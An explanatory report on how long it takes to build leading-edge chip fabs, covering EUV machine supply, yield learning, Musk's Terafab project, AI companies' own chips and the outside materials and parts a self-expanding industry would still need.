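The gap in construction time between the United States and Taiwan used to be smaller. TrendForce reports that a study of 635 fabs from 1990 to 2020, by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that the average time from groundbreaking to production was 736 days in the United States, 654 in Taiwan and 584 in Japan. Exyte attributes Taiwan's present speed largely to practice. Exyte says builders there do the same job every day, so they can work from drawings with half the detail that a Western crew would want.

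The machines take at least 18 months to arrive, according to the analyst Peddie in *Terafab*. The hardest to get is the EUV lithography machine. The only supplier, the Dutch company ASML, sold 48 in 2025 (ASML, *Annual Report 2025*). The standard model costs roughly $250 million, and a newer model called High-NA, which prints finer patterns, costs about $400 million, Wccftech reports. ASML has the capacity to make about 65 standard machines in 2026 and plans to increase that by 30% in 2027 (ASML, 2026). In July it was still investigating a further 30% increase in 2028, which would bring capacity to about 110.

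Even so, by October ASML expected to fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028, and some customers were asking about orders for 2030, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *ASML's planned Low-NA EUV machine price hikes reportedly frustrate TSMC* reports that customers have already booked nearly all of the 2027 output.

A large fab would need about 17 EUV machines, a quarter of ASML's 2026 output, if it started 50,000 wafers a month, each wafer went through an EUV machine 20 times, and each machine handled 2,000 wafers a day. That daily rate is well below a machine's rated speed, to allow for maintenance and the slower exposures that fine patterns need. A newcomer ordering now would probably wait until 2028 or later unless another customer sold it a place in the queue.

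### Memory, packaging, chemicals and people

A firm with its own processor fab would still need a source of high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. In January 2026 ASML's managers expected memory to be very scarce all year, according to Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. To make its own memory, the firm would have to start a second programme on a similar scale. Semiconductor Engineering's *Annual Global IC Fabs And Facilities Report* says SK hynix may spend about $407 billion on a single cluster of memory fabs in South Korea.

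Packaging capacity is also scarce. Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026), a blog post, describes it as a tighter constraint than chipmaking, even though TSMC is adding about 80% a year to its capacity for the type that AI processors use. Production also needs photoresists, polishing liquids and extremely pure gases, which come from a few suppliers worldwide.

Experienced people may be the hardest to replace. *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025) reports that TSMC has more than 83,000 employees, 87% of whom work in Taiwan. Most of its main suppliers have factories there too, so the people who built a machine are nearby if it drifts out of tolerance at night. A TSMC executive says the company can get anything it needs within an hour.

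### What happened in Arizona

Building a chip factory and starting production can take years even when the builder already knows how to make the chips, as TSMC's fabs in Phoenix, Arizona, show. TSMC chose the site in 2020, broke ground in April 2021 and began volume production three and a half years later, in late 2024. It used a process called N4, which it had already run in Taiwan for more than two years.

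Labor problems and permitting delayed TSMC's Arizona factory. The company could not find enough skilled staff to install the machines, and it had disputes with workers over safety and management, according to Fortune's *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan in win for U.S. push* (2024). Patel and colleagues write that American permits take about twice as long as Taiwanese ones. TSMC brought over contractors it had worked with in Taiwan to keep the project on schedule.

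The second Arizona fab has taken longer. In December 2022 TSMC (2022) said that construction had begun and production would start in 2026. TSMC completed the structure in 2025 but did not plan to start moving machines in until the last quarter of 2026, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). Production is now due in the second half of 2027, almost five years after construction started. TSMC could probably have gone faster if it had urgently wanted chips from that building. In October 2026 it was planning another fab for the same generation of chips in Tainan, Taiwan, with production to start in the first half of 2028, according to *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (Evertiq, 2026).

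Yields in Arizona have been good. In October 2024 the head of TSMC Arizona said that early yields were about four percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan. Patel and colleagues note that most of the early Arizona chips were about 1 cm², while the Tainan fabs were making Nvidia processors of almost 8 cm². By the formula above, that difference in size can easily change the yield by more than four points. The City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* now describes the yields as comparable. A company can evidently move a mature process to another continent without losing much yield, provided that it sends experienced people with it.

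A fault at one supplier can still disrupt production. An outage at a plant owned by Linde, the Arizona fab's gas supplier, sent impure gas into the production line and ruined millions of dollars' worth of wafers. The fab's profit that quarter was $1.4 million, down from $140 million the quarter before.

Estimates of how much more it costs to build a fab in the United States than in Taiwan vary. TrendForce's *TSMC's $265B U.S. Bet* (2026) quotes TSMC's finance chief as saying four to five times as much, while Exyte says twice as much. Machines cost about the same everywhere, so the total rises by less. If the building is a fifth of the cost of a Taiwanese fab, doubling that part adds 20% to the total, and multiplying it by four or five adds 60% to 80%. The research firm TechInsights estimates that an Arizona wafer costs less than 10% more than a Taiwanese one, according to Xataka On's *The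 U.S. Wins*, which fits Exyte's ratio better. TSMC also has a reason to emphasise its costs when negotiating prices and subsidies. For a firm racing to keep its lead, even an extra 80% would matter less than the years of delay.

### Why yield takes time to improve

TSMC already knew how to run the N4 process when it brought it to Arizona. When a process is new, the first wafers may contain few working chips. Engineers inspect a batch, trace each fault to a step, change the settings and run another batch. Asked about Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in April 2026 that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to bring up to full output, with "no shortcuts" (Nenni, 2026, *TSMC to Elon Musk*).

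A leading-edge wafer spends about three months in the fab, because each patterned layer takes a day or so. That allows only about four full-length experiments a year if each depends on the result of the last. The time needed is roughly

time = number of rounds × (days in the fab + days of analysis)

Suppose a new process needs eight rounds, and engineers take 15 days to analyse each. The table shows what better AI could save.

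| Case | Rounds | Days in the fab | Days of analysis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human engineers | 8 | 90 | 15 | 840 days |
| Instant analysis | 8 | 90 | 0 | 720 days |
| Instant analysis, better-chosen experiments | 4 | 90 | 0 | 360 days |
| The same, with priority wafers | 4 | 50 | 0 | 200 days |

Choosing experiments well enough to halve the number needed saves a year, while faster analysis alone saves little time. Moving test wafers to the front of every queue also saves time, but a fab can do this for only a few at a time because they delay the others.

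Engineers can avoid waiting three months for every answer by testing many settings in parallel, or by running a wafer through only the few steps in question, which takes days. But an error in an early layer may cause damage only when a much later layer is added, and a partial test will miss that damage.

Rare faults also take a lot of wafers to find. If a fault ruins one phone-sized chip in 10,000 and a wafer holds 600 of them, collecting 100 examples takes about 1,700 wafers. Larger producers therefore learn faster than a newcomer with one small test line, which would see far fewer faults a month. TSMC is starting its 2-nanometre process (the name of a technology generation, no longer the size of any part) in five fabs at once with identical settings, so an improvement in one can go straight to the others.

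### What AI already does in chipmaking

In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (2023), Keren Kanarik of the equipment maker Lam Research and colleagues tested algorithms against engineers. Each had to find settings for a simulated etching step while spending as little as possible on virtual experiments. The engineers were better at finding roughly where good settings lay, and the algorithms were better at the final tuning. Having an expert begin and an algorithm finish cost half as much as using the expert alone. A much more capable AI might do both parts well. But the test covered only one of the thousand steps in making a chip, and the simulation gave results immediately.

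AI companies' hardware has also sped up the calculations behind lithography. Light bends around the edges of such small patterns, so engineers distort the design on the mask to get the right shape on the wafer. Samsung said in October 2025 that Nvidia's processors and software had made these calculations 20 times faster. If they once took two weeks, they now take less than a day, which saves about 13 days each time a design changes, but the wafer still spends three months in the fab.

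ASML uses AI to predict how tiny disturbances will shift a pattern, since a temperature change of a thousandth of a degree can matter. It also uses AI to diagnose faults in machines at customers' sites and to speed up its own research, but its annual report gives no figure for the time saved. Exyte recommends running a digital model of a fab before construction to find problems early. These methods are useful, but none has come close to halving the total time it takes to get from a new process to a good yield.

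### Possible shortcuts

Superhuman software would probably help most, and soonest, by getting more output from existing machines. Chipmakers own more than 300 EUV machines, and raising the output of those machines by 10% would be equivalent to adding about 30 new ones, almost half of what ASML makes in a year. ASML already sells upgrades of this kind. One of its models now handles 230 wafers an hour and its successor 260, according to *阿斯麥2026Q1業績直播* (業績會第一現場, 2026). AI could find more such gains by scheduling wafers better and predicting breakdowns. However, the extra output would go to TSMC, Samsung and Intel, which own the machines, and the AI firm would have to negotiate for a share of it.

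A process with fewer steps has fewer chances to fail. If each step succeeds 99.95% of the time, cutting 1,000 steps to 700 raises the share of surviving chips from 61% to 70%. High-NA machines cut the number of steps for some layers. Intel said in 2025 that one High-NA exposure and fewer than ten steps could replace three exposures and about 40 steps. Intel had received its first High-NA machine in late 2023, but ASML did not announce volume production until July 2026, in *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026), and then only for some layers of some Intel processors.

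The High-NA machines also still break down too often. They were available about 80% of the time early in 2026, and ASML hopes to reach 90% by the end of the year, according to Bits&Chips' *ASML expects High-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year end*. ASML's engineers are finding the weak parts by running the machines. AI can diagnose each failure faster, but it can do little to speed up the wear that reveals weak parts.

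The firm could also accept worse chips. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, has made fairly advanced chips without EUV by exposing each layer several times with older light sources, which adds steps and lowers yield. These chips use more electricity for the same computation, so the approach would suit a firm with plenty of power but too few chips, whereas an American firm would probably be short of both.

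Hiring experts is more promising. They know which experiments failed, and companies seldom publish that. Peddie says that no newcomer has built a competitive leading-edge fab in modern times, but the Japanese company Rapidus may become the first. Founded in 2022, it licensed technology from IBM, sent its staff to learn from IBM's engineers and made prototype 2-nanometre transistors in 2025. It aims to start volume production in 2027, five years after its founding. That would be fast for a newcomer, but Rapidus has yet to show a good yield at volume, and it had generous government support.

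A rich firm could save more time by buying Intel, which already has the fabs, the EUV machines and the staff. Intel's yields on its newest process have reportedly risen from 65% to as high as 85%. The US government has owned about a tenth of Intel since August 2025 and would have a say in any sale.

### Copying ASML's machine

If ASML refused to sell to the firm or couldn't make enough machines for it, the firm might try to build its own. ASML's experience suggests how hard that would be. ASML put a small team on EUV in 2001 and shipped prototypes in 2006, and researchers in New York State used one to make the first full-sized test chips in 2008, according to ASML's *Making EUV*. ASML's *Our business strategy* says its 2010 model produced one watt of EUV light, far too little for production. By 2012 the project cost more than ASML could afford, so Intel, TSMC and Samsung paid €3.85 billion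 for shares in the company and another €1.38 billion for research, according to Winston. Chipmakers began volume production with EUV only around 2019.

China is trying to catch up in EUV lithography. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype machine early that year. According to Asia Times, the machine fills almost an entire factory floor and generates EUV light, but it had not yet made a working chip. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic.

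The Chinese project has much of what a firm with superhuman software would hope to supply. StratNews Global's *China's 'Manhattan Project' Targets Semiconductors* reports that former ASML engineers reverse-engineered the EUV machine, using parts from older ASML machines sold second-hand. About 100 recent graduates take parts apart and copy them, according to Ground News' *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West*. The telecoms company Huawei coordinates thousands of engineers at companies and state institutes across the country. Even so, the people involved expect the first working chips three to five years after the first EUV light, and good yields would take longer.

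The main gap is in the optics, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China's Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine*. Almost every material absorbs EUV light, including air and glass, so the machine guides it with mirrors in a vacuum. The German company Zeiss makes these mirrors and takes months to produce each one. If a mirror were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a tenth of a millimetre, TrendForce reports. Even with a perfect description of such a mirror, the firm would need polishing and coating machines, instruments accurate enough to check the surface, and practice to make one.

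The whole machine has over 100,000 components from 5,000 suppliers, according to an article by leading figures in the Chinese chip industry that user nl quotes in *Build China's ASML*. AI could help redesign some of those parts so that more companies could make them, but each substitute would need its own trials. A firm without former ASML staff or salvaged parts would probably not beat China's timetable, even with much better AI. Helping ASML and Zeiss raise their output would be quicker, if they agreed.

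### How much time AI could save

The table estimates how long an American fab would take from the first permit application to full output. The usual times come from Exyte and Wei. The shorter times are a judgement and assume a very capable AI, experienced staff and a process already proven elsewhere.

| Stage | Usual time | With far better AI | What AI cannot supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permits and design | 14 months | 6 months | Official decisions and comment periods |
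| Construction | 24 months | 18 months | Crews, materials and deliveries |
| Reaching full output | 12 to 24 months | 6 to 12 months | Wafers and time in the fab |
| Total | 50 to 62 months | 30 to 36 months | |

Better AI might therefore save about two years out of four or five, but only if the machines arrive on time. A firm that started in December 2026 would need its EUV machines by about the end of 2028, so it would have to order them almost immediately. If it also had to develop its own process, it could start that research during construction, but only on a test line that already had EUV machines.

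### Recognising a working fab

A groundbreaking ceremony or a finished building is weak evidence that a firm will soon produce chips. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that TSMC broke ground on 4 December 2026 without giving a production date. Deliveries of EUV machines are a better early sign, because few companies buy them and none would leave them idle for long. Other signs are the firm hiring hundreds of engineers who have brought a fab up to full output before, and signing long-term contracts for memory and packaging.

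A firm has succeeded when its fab ships thousands of wafers of large chips every month for several quarters, with yields that stay close to TSMC's on chips of the same size. The processors should then be running in data centres. Small test chips are weak evidence of success, because a process with far too many defects to make AI processors can still produce many small chips that work.

A firm is stuck if its building has stood without machines for a year, or if it keeps announcing prototypes without reporting monthly output. It still depends on others if it makes good wafers but has to fly them to Taiwan for packaging, as TSMC did with the first chips from Arizona.

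## AI companies' attempts to make their own chips

Most large AI companies now design some of their own chips, but they pay TSMC or Samsung to manufacture them. Elon Musk's companies want to manufacture their own chips as well, and have begun building their Terafab plant in Texas.

### Designing, reserving and owning

To design a chip, engineers decide what its circuits should do and where each one goes. They send the finished design, a computer file, to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. Designing a new AI processor typically takes a few hundred engineers two or three years, often with help from a specialist such as the American company Broadcom. Nearly all of this work happens on computers, so a firm with a large cognitive lead could do it much faster. Chips the firm designed itself would also be cheaper than Nvidia's. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so a processor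 that it sells for $30,000 costs it roughly $7,500 to supply. But the firm may not be able to get its chips made, because the foundry may have no spare capacity.

A company can reserve capacity at a foundry by committing years ahead to buy a set amount or by paying part of the price in advance. In July 2025, for example, Samsung signed a $16.5 billion contract to make chips for Tesla until the end of 2033. The foundry still decides when to expand. A company that owns a fab makes that decision itself but has to keep the fab busy, because the machines lose value whether or not they are running.

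The table shows where the main firms stood in late 2026.

| Company | Its own AI chips | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Google | TPU, in use since 2015 | TSMC |
| Amazon | Trainium | TSMC |
| Microsoft | Maia | TSMC |
| Meta | MTIA | TSMC |
| OpenAI | A design with Broadcom, planned for use from late 2026 | TSMC |
| Anthropic | None in use | Reportedly turning to Samsung |
| Tesla | AI5 and earlier chips for cars and robots | TSMC and Samsung |
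| SpaceX | D3, planned for satellites | Terafab, if it succeeds |

Google has the most experience and rents its chips to competitors. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia, but the press reported in October 2026 that it was turning to Samsung's 2-nanometre process for its own chips. If it does, it will depend less on its rivals' chips and on TSMC, and more on Samsung. SpaceX also designs chips, but Musk said in August that it would build its AI computing platform only on Nvidia chips, according to Fortune (2026).

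Some firms are also looking for alternatives to TSMC for chip packaging. Electronics360's *Intel joins Tesla’s Terafab project* (2026) mentions that Google and Amazon might have Intel package their AI chips. Switching suppliers can ease a shortage, but it doesn't give either company its own factory.

### Sam Altman's plan of 2024

In February 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was seeking $5 trillion to $7 trillion to expand the world's supply of chips and the power to run them. Under the plan, investors would pay for dozens of fabs, which an experienced chipmaker such as TSMC would build and run. In June, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said Altman was too aggressive for him to believe.

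By October 2024, Reuters reported, OpenAI had set aside the idea of its own fabs because of the cost and time, and was working with Broadcom on a chip for TSMC to make. A year later OpenAI announced a plan with Broadcom to install 10 GW of such chips by the end of 2029. Even the most ambitious version of Altman's plan had a chipmaker running the fabs, so it never tested whether an AI company could run one.

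### Terafab, from March to November 2026

Musk announced the Terafab chip project in Austin, Texas, on 21 March 2026. Carlson and Grush (2026), in *Musk says Tesla, SpaceX, xAI chip project to kick off in Texas*, report that he wanted to make enough chips each year for 100 to 200 GW of computing on Earth and a terawatt (1,000 GW) in space. A terawatt is about three-quarters of the capacity of all American power stations. Musk said that his existing suppliers, including Samsung, TSMC and the memory maker Micron, would not expand fast enough. He gave no dates. Early cost estimates ranged from $20 billion to $25 billion.

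Intel joined Terafab on 7 April, according to The Next Web's *Intel joins Musk’s Terafab as foundry partner in $25B chip megaproject* (2026). Observers first expected Terafab to use 18A, Intel's newest working process. Later that month, Musk told Tesla's investors that he planned to use 18A's successor, 14A, which he called "not yet totally complete", according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says his TeraFab facilities will use Intel's 14A process technology*.

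Tesla and SpaceX divided the work. Tesla is building a research fab beside its car factory in Austin for about $3 billion, and SpaceX is responsible for the first phase of the full-scale plant. The research fab will handle a few thousand wafers a month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon’s Terafab Is Moving at “Light Speed”* (2026).

On 6 August the governor of Texas announced that the main plant would go in Grimes County, north-west of Houston. The first phase would cost more than $16.8 billion and create 3,000 jobs, and the finished site would have 100 million square feet of floor space, more than five times that of the world's largest building. *Everything's bigger in Texas* (Hong, 2026) reports that Texas offered a $30 million grant, and that the project applied for ten-year limits on school taxes, warning that it would probably leave the state if it didn't get them. By late September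 builders had poured concrete foundations, according to the Russian technology site iXBT.

In early October Musk confirmed that he was talking to TSMC. HardverFokusz.hu's *TSMC és Elon Musk közös félvezetőgyárat tervez* (2026) reports that Terafab had offered TSMC financial support, shares and guaranteed purchases. It also reports that Terafab had begun ordering machines from the leading toolmakers ASML, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron, though this Hungarian site is a weak source for such an important claim.

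Musk and TSMC soon disagreed over who would run the fab. On 7 October Musk said that his companies would build and operate Terafab themselves, and that TSMC might at most sublease part of it. Eight days later Wei told investors that any fab coming out of the talks "has to be run by TSMC" (Zhang, 2026, *TSMC Weighs Texas Expansion, Confirms Talks With Musk’s Terafab*).

On 20 October Musk said the research fab would produce a working test chip in about May or June 2027, and volume production would start in the third or fourth quarter of 2028. He put "big error bars" on this timeline and called it insanely fast. When an analyst asked whether SpaceX had ordered EUV machines, Musk did not answer directly but thanked ASML and other suppliers for speeding up deliveries (Cherney, 2026, *SpaceX and Tesla’s Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says*).

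Terafab has since told equipment makers informally that it wants to make a million wafers a month after 2032, including 700,000 for memory. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk’s Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032* reports that Terafab's buyers visited Japan and asked some toolmakers to deliver within months.

### How much of Terafab would be Musk's own

| Part of the project | Where it comes from |
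|---|---|
| Chip designs | Tesla and SpaceX |
| Land, power and water | SpaceX and related companies |
| Process for making processors | Intel, apparently under licence |
| Process for making memory | Not settled in public |
| Packaging | Designed with Intel's help, using bought machines |
| Production machines | ASML and other toolmakers |
| Experienced staff | Recruits from established chipmakers |

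Musk's companies have gained more independence with the site than with any other part of the project. Peddie reports in *Tesla, SpaceX bet big on Terafab* that SpaceX will build gas-fired power plants there and bypass the Texas grid, and that a Musk-affiliated company bought a reservoir that once cooled a coal plant. This should avoid some of the usual delays. But nearly 900 of the county's roughly 30,000 residents have signed a petition for strict pollution controls, and SpaceX's gas turbines elsewhere have already led to a lawsuit.

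Terafab is much less independent in manufacturing. Peddie describes Intel as licensing its process to Terafab without operating the fab, and notes that Tesla hired Gary Jiang, who had worked at Intel for 17 years, to put Intel's 14A process into use. SpaceX's stock-market filing is vaguer. According to Zhang, it says that Intel will contribute expertise, and that Tesla and SpaceX have agreed only on a general framework and must still negotiate specific projects, dates and spending. Neither Intel nor Musk's companies have explained how they will work together in practice. Terafab may therefore have a detailed licence, or the companies may mostly just intend to agree on one.

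Memory is a larger gap, since it accounts for 70% of the planned wafers. Securities analyst Andrew Lu, quoted in techsoda's *Terafab Partnership*, thinks Terafab will probably have to license memory technology from South Korea. By licensing it, the companies that own the technology would help create a competitor the size of Samsung.

Like any other newcomer, Terafab has to get its machines from outside suppliers. *Hanmi Semiconductor reportedly lands first back-end foothold at Terafab* (Li, 2026) reports that Terafab ordered packaging equipment from a South Korean company. *Elon Musk expands South Korean supplier network for Terafab* (Tsai, 2026) says it has approached suppliers of almost everything else, down to basic piping components.

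If the fab works, Musk's companies can decide which chips to make first, and no foundry can give their place to another customer. They will still need to license each later generation of process unless they learn to develop their own, and they will need spare parts and service from ASML for as long as its machines run.

### The schedule and the size

Musk is very unlikely to meet the 2028 date, which would require starting volume production about two years after pouring the foundations. TSMC's first Arizona fab took three and a half years, even with a proven process. At that pace, Terafab would start production around early 2030. Intel, which invented the 14A process that Terafab would use, does not expect to make the chips in high volume until 2029, according to 24/7 Wall St. Intel has also delayed the opening of its first Ohio fab to 2031, eWeek's *Intel to Help Build Elon Musk’s Terafab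 AI Chip Plant for Robotics* reports.

The plan already seems to have slipped. In May, 24/7 Wall St. expected the research fab to make small batches of Tesla's AI5 chip in 2026. Musk now promises only a test chip, no earlier than mid-2027. It would be made of SRAM, a simple type of memory that chipmakers use to refine a new process. His record suggests further delay. A *New York Times* analysis cited by Peddie examined more than 600 of Musk's public predictions and commitments and found that he had delivered fewer than one in five as promised.

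Musk also hopes to learn faster than other chipmakers by putting every stage on one site, including making the masks. InternetUA's *Terafab Ілона Маска планує вийти на масштаби Samsung із виробництва чипів* (2026) reports that he wants to cut the time to create a new processor from 6–9 months to a few weeks. Using one site would save the time spent on shipping and waiting between companies. But even a wafer given priority takes perhaps 50 days in the fab, so a few weeks is realistic only for partial tests or much simpler chips.

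Analysts who see merit in Terafab point mainly to demand and cost. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape* argues that Musk's companies already buy enough chips to potentially justify a dedicated fab. Peddie thinks the economics look sound on paper because the companies would keep the profit a foundry normally takes. *Can Intel Foundry's Advanced Packaging Bring the Terafab Vision to the Stars?* (Burke, 2026) treats Intel's packaging as an important benefit for Terafab.

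The financial risk is that the fab opens before there is enough demand for its chips. Peddie reports that three-quarters of the planned space is for chips used in orbit and the rest for robots and vehicles. SpaceX has yet to build its orbital data centres, and Tesla is only starting to make its humanoid robots. If either project is late, the fab's expensive machines will stand idle. Hsiao (2026), in *Musk's Terafab reportedly targets memory output on par with Samsung's DRAM capacity*, reports that suppliers and analysts doubt both the schedule and the demand.

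Money is not the main obstacle to the first phase, which has an announced budget of $16.8 billion. Fortune reports that SpaceX's capital spending was $18.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone. But $16.8 billion would not quite pay for one large fab, which Exyte prices at over $20 billion, and the long-term target is many times bigger than the first phase.

Samsung, the largest maker of DRAM (the working memory in computers), can process 650,000 to 700,000 DRAM wafers a month, according to InternetUA. It has made DRAM since 1983. TSMC can process roughly 1.4 million wafers a month, but that includes old processes for cheap chips. Its two newest generations, the fair comparison for Terafab's 300,000 processor wafers, probably account for about 250,000. Musk is therefore proposing to match both the world's largest memory maker and the most advanced part of the world's largest foundry.

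If a large fab processes 50,000 wafers a month, the processors alone would need six fabs, which would cost at least $120 billion. They would also need about 100 EUV machines at the rate used earlier, or about a year and a half of ASML's output at its 2026 rate. The memory would need more fabs and machines. To get from 3,000 wafers a month in mid-2027 to a million at the end of 2032, Terafab would have to double its output every eight months, while ASML plans to raise its output by about 30% a year.

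Even a million wafers a month would fall well short of a terawatt a year. If each processor wafer holds 65 large AI chips, two-thirds of them work, and each working chip uses a kilowatt, then 300,000 processor wafers a month would supply about 156 GW of computing a year. That is within Musk's goal for Earth but less than a sixth of his goal for space. A terawatt a year would take about 1.9 million processor wafers a month, more than TSMC's total capacity today.

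The best evidence of progress at Terafab will be EUV machines arriving in Grimes County, followed by a published licence agreement with Intel and a named source of memory technology. The 2027 test chip will show only that the research fab can run wafers from start to finish.

### Could an AI company build its own fabs?

An AI company could make its own chips if it licensed the process and bought the machines. The table gives rough estimates of the time from the decision to build until full output at a good yield. The column for far better AI assumes the company also has plenty of money and experienced staff.

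| What the company builds | On past experience | With far better AI | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fab with a licensed process | 4 to 6 years | 2.5 to 4 years | Whether the machines arrive on time |
| A fab with its own process | 8 to 12 years | 5 to 8 years | How many experiments AI can save |
| A chip industry with its own machines | 15 to 25 years | 8 to 15 years | Whether AI finds an easier way to print chips |

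Terafab belongs in the first row. Full output between 2030 and 2032 looks more realistic than 2028, and it would take longer if Intel's 14A process is late. Terafab is a weak test of what a lead in AI is worth, because Intel is supplying the manufacturing process and other firms have stronger models than SpaceX.

Developing a process takes longer than getting one from an established chipmaker, because the company has to find thousands of settings itself. Rapidus's five-year plan depends on having started with IBM's research. SMIC, founded in 2000, did not begin making 14-nanometre chips in volume until 2019. Even Intel, after four decades in the business, was about three years late with its 10-nanometre process. Far better AI might help a company avoid many of the failed experiments behind such delays, but nobody knows how many. The estimate of five to eight years assumes it would avoid at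 least half.

A company that wanted to do without outside toolmakers would have to build its own versions of ASML's lithography machines and of the machines that deposit, etch and inspect each layer of a chip. ASML took about 18 years to develop EUV lithography alone, and China's attempt to copy it may not produce a working chip until 2030. An AI company would start further behind than China and is unlikely to have a complete set of competitive machines before the mid-2030s.

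A different printing method could shorten this. The American start-up Substrate said in October 2025 that it had used X-rays from a particle accelerator to print patterns as fine as those from ASML's best machines, and that it aimed to make chips by 2028. If the method worked in mass production, a company would not have to copy ASML's mirrors, though it would still need all the other machines.

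## Materials and parts that must be bought from others

A firm with its own chip factories would still need magnets for its motors, copper for its cables, and bearings for almost everything that turns. If it can't produce one of these, its growth depends on suppliers who can. EUV machines are an extreme example, but a shortage of much cheaper parts can also stop a factory.

### What NASA found about self-copying factories

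NASA studied this problem in the summer of 1980, when a team at the University of Santa Clara designed a factory that would build copies of itself on the Moon. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes a 100-ton "seed" that would turn lunar soil into another 100 tons of machinery each year. A NASA workshop in 1979 calculated that ordinary machines would need 6,000 years to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon. Self-copying machines would need less than 20 years, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004).

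The closure of a self-copying factory is the share of its own parts and materials that it can make. Freitas and Gilbreath cite estimates of 90% to 96% for manufacturing in space. The rest are "vitamin parts", such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments. They weigh little, but the factory cannot copy itself without them.

The last few percent of inputs are the hardest for the factory to make itself because making one part creates a need for others. To make its own bearings, the factory needs a bearing grinder, which has parts that the factory may not make either. If each part on the list of missing parts adds m new ones on average, the full list is 1/(1−m) times as long as the original. At m = 0.5 the list doubles, at 0.9 it grows tenfold, and at 1 or more it never ends. The factory also has to make each part fast enough. If it makes enough of everything except bearings, it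 can grow only as fast as its supply of bearings.

Rare materials pose a similar problem. The NASA team's own design used 18 chemical elements, and the factory would have to process 45 kilograms of lunar soil to get enough of all of them for one kilogram of machinery. If the machinery used the 84 elements in the team's estimate for US industry, the factory would have to process almost 3,000 kilograms. In either case, no more than 14 kilograms of soil would supply the first 90% of the material. The team concluded that importing the last 5% to 10% might well be cheaper than extracting it.

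Later designs mostly follow that advice. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020) proposes a spacecraft that would carry its circuits and optics from Earth and make much of the rest. *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2016) points out the drawback that imports grow as fast as the industry does. Within a few decades, even tiny computer chips would cost too much to launch, and the Moon would need its own lithography machines. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) argues that lunar industry could reach full closure with some material from asteroids if it used simple designs.

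All of this is theoretical. NASA never funded the development programme that the 1980 team proposed, and the 90% to 96% estimates were for factories that made other products, not copies of themselves. A firm on Earth would have better ores and could order missing parts, but it would need the same long list of parts.

### Running out of money or running out of parts

If suppliers will sell as much as the firm can afford, its limit is

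new capital per year = export earnings / imported share

where export earnings are what the firm earns from outsiders and can spend on parts. With $200 billion a year and an imported share of 5%, it can add $4 trillion of capital a year. At 1% it could add $20 trillion, and at 20% only $1 trillion. The $200 billion is about three times Anthropic's present annual revenue.

A firm that started with $1 trillion of capital and doubled it every year would hit the $4 trillion limit in its third year, when it would reach $8 trillion. After that it would add $4 trillion a year, and would reach $50 trillion thirteen and a half years after it started, instead of in less than six. It could raise the limit by selling some of what its factories make, but it could not then use those goods to build new factories.

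Offering more money will not get the firm more of a part if nobody can make more of it. The world produces roughly $85 billion a year of machine tools, which are the lathes, mills and grinders that cut metal into precise shapes. If machine tools account for 5% of the cost of new plant, the world's output would equip $1.7 trillion of plant a year, and the firm would need more than that in its second year of doubling. If it could get a quarter of the output, it could add about $425 billion of plant a year, however much it offered. High prices would encourage toolmakers to expand, but they need machine tools to do so.

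### Who supplies the main inputs

The table covers the inputs outside chipmaking that seem most likely to hold a firm back. The times for new plants are rough estimates and assume that the builder can get the equipment.

| Input | Who supplies it | Time to add supply |
|---|---|---|
| Rare-earth magnets | China makes 94% of the strongest type | 2 to 4 years for a magnet plant, 3 to 5 for a refinery |
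| Copper | Many countries mine it, but China has half of smelting capacity | 17.5 years from discovery to production for a mine |
| Gallium, for radar and power electronics | China makes almost all raw gallium | 2 to 3 years at an existing alumina refinery |
| Tungsten, for cutting tools | China mines about 80% | 2 to 5 years to reopen an old mine |
| Battery-grade graphite | China makes over 90% | 3 to 5 years for a plant |
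| Machine tools | China, Germany and Japan make more than half | 1 to 3 years for a new factory |
| Precision bearings | Six Swedish, German, Japanese and American companies have over half of sales | 1 to 3 years for a new factory |

Rare earths are 17 metals that occur in many places but are hard to separate from one another. Neodymium goes into the strong, compact magnets in robot joints and electric cars, and a little dysprosium or terbium keeps the magnets working when they get hot. The IEA says China mined 60% of the rare earths for magnets in 2024 and refined 91%. Outside China, buyers may wait several years for refining and magnet-making equipment. According to the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026*, only one company outside China supplies the equipment for a key step in making the best magnets, reportedly at more than ten times the price in China.

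Only one or two companies supply the specialised machines for refining gallium to the highest purity, and only a handful supply the key equipment for graphite. Batteries need both graphite and cathode material, which contains the lithium. The IEA calculates that planned cathode plants outside the leading producer could use only about a third of the lithium expected from mines outside that producer.

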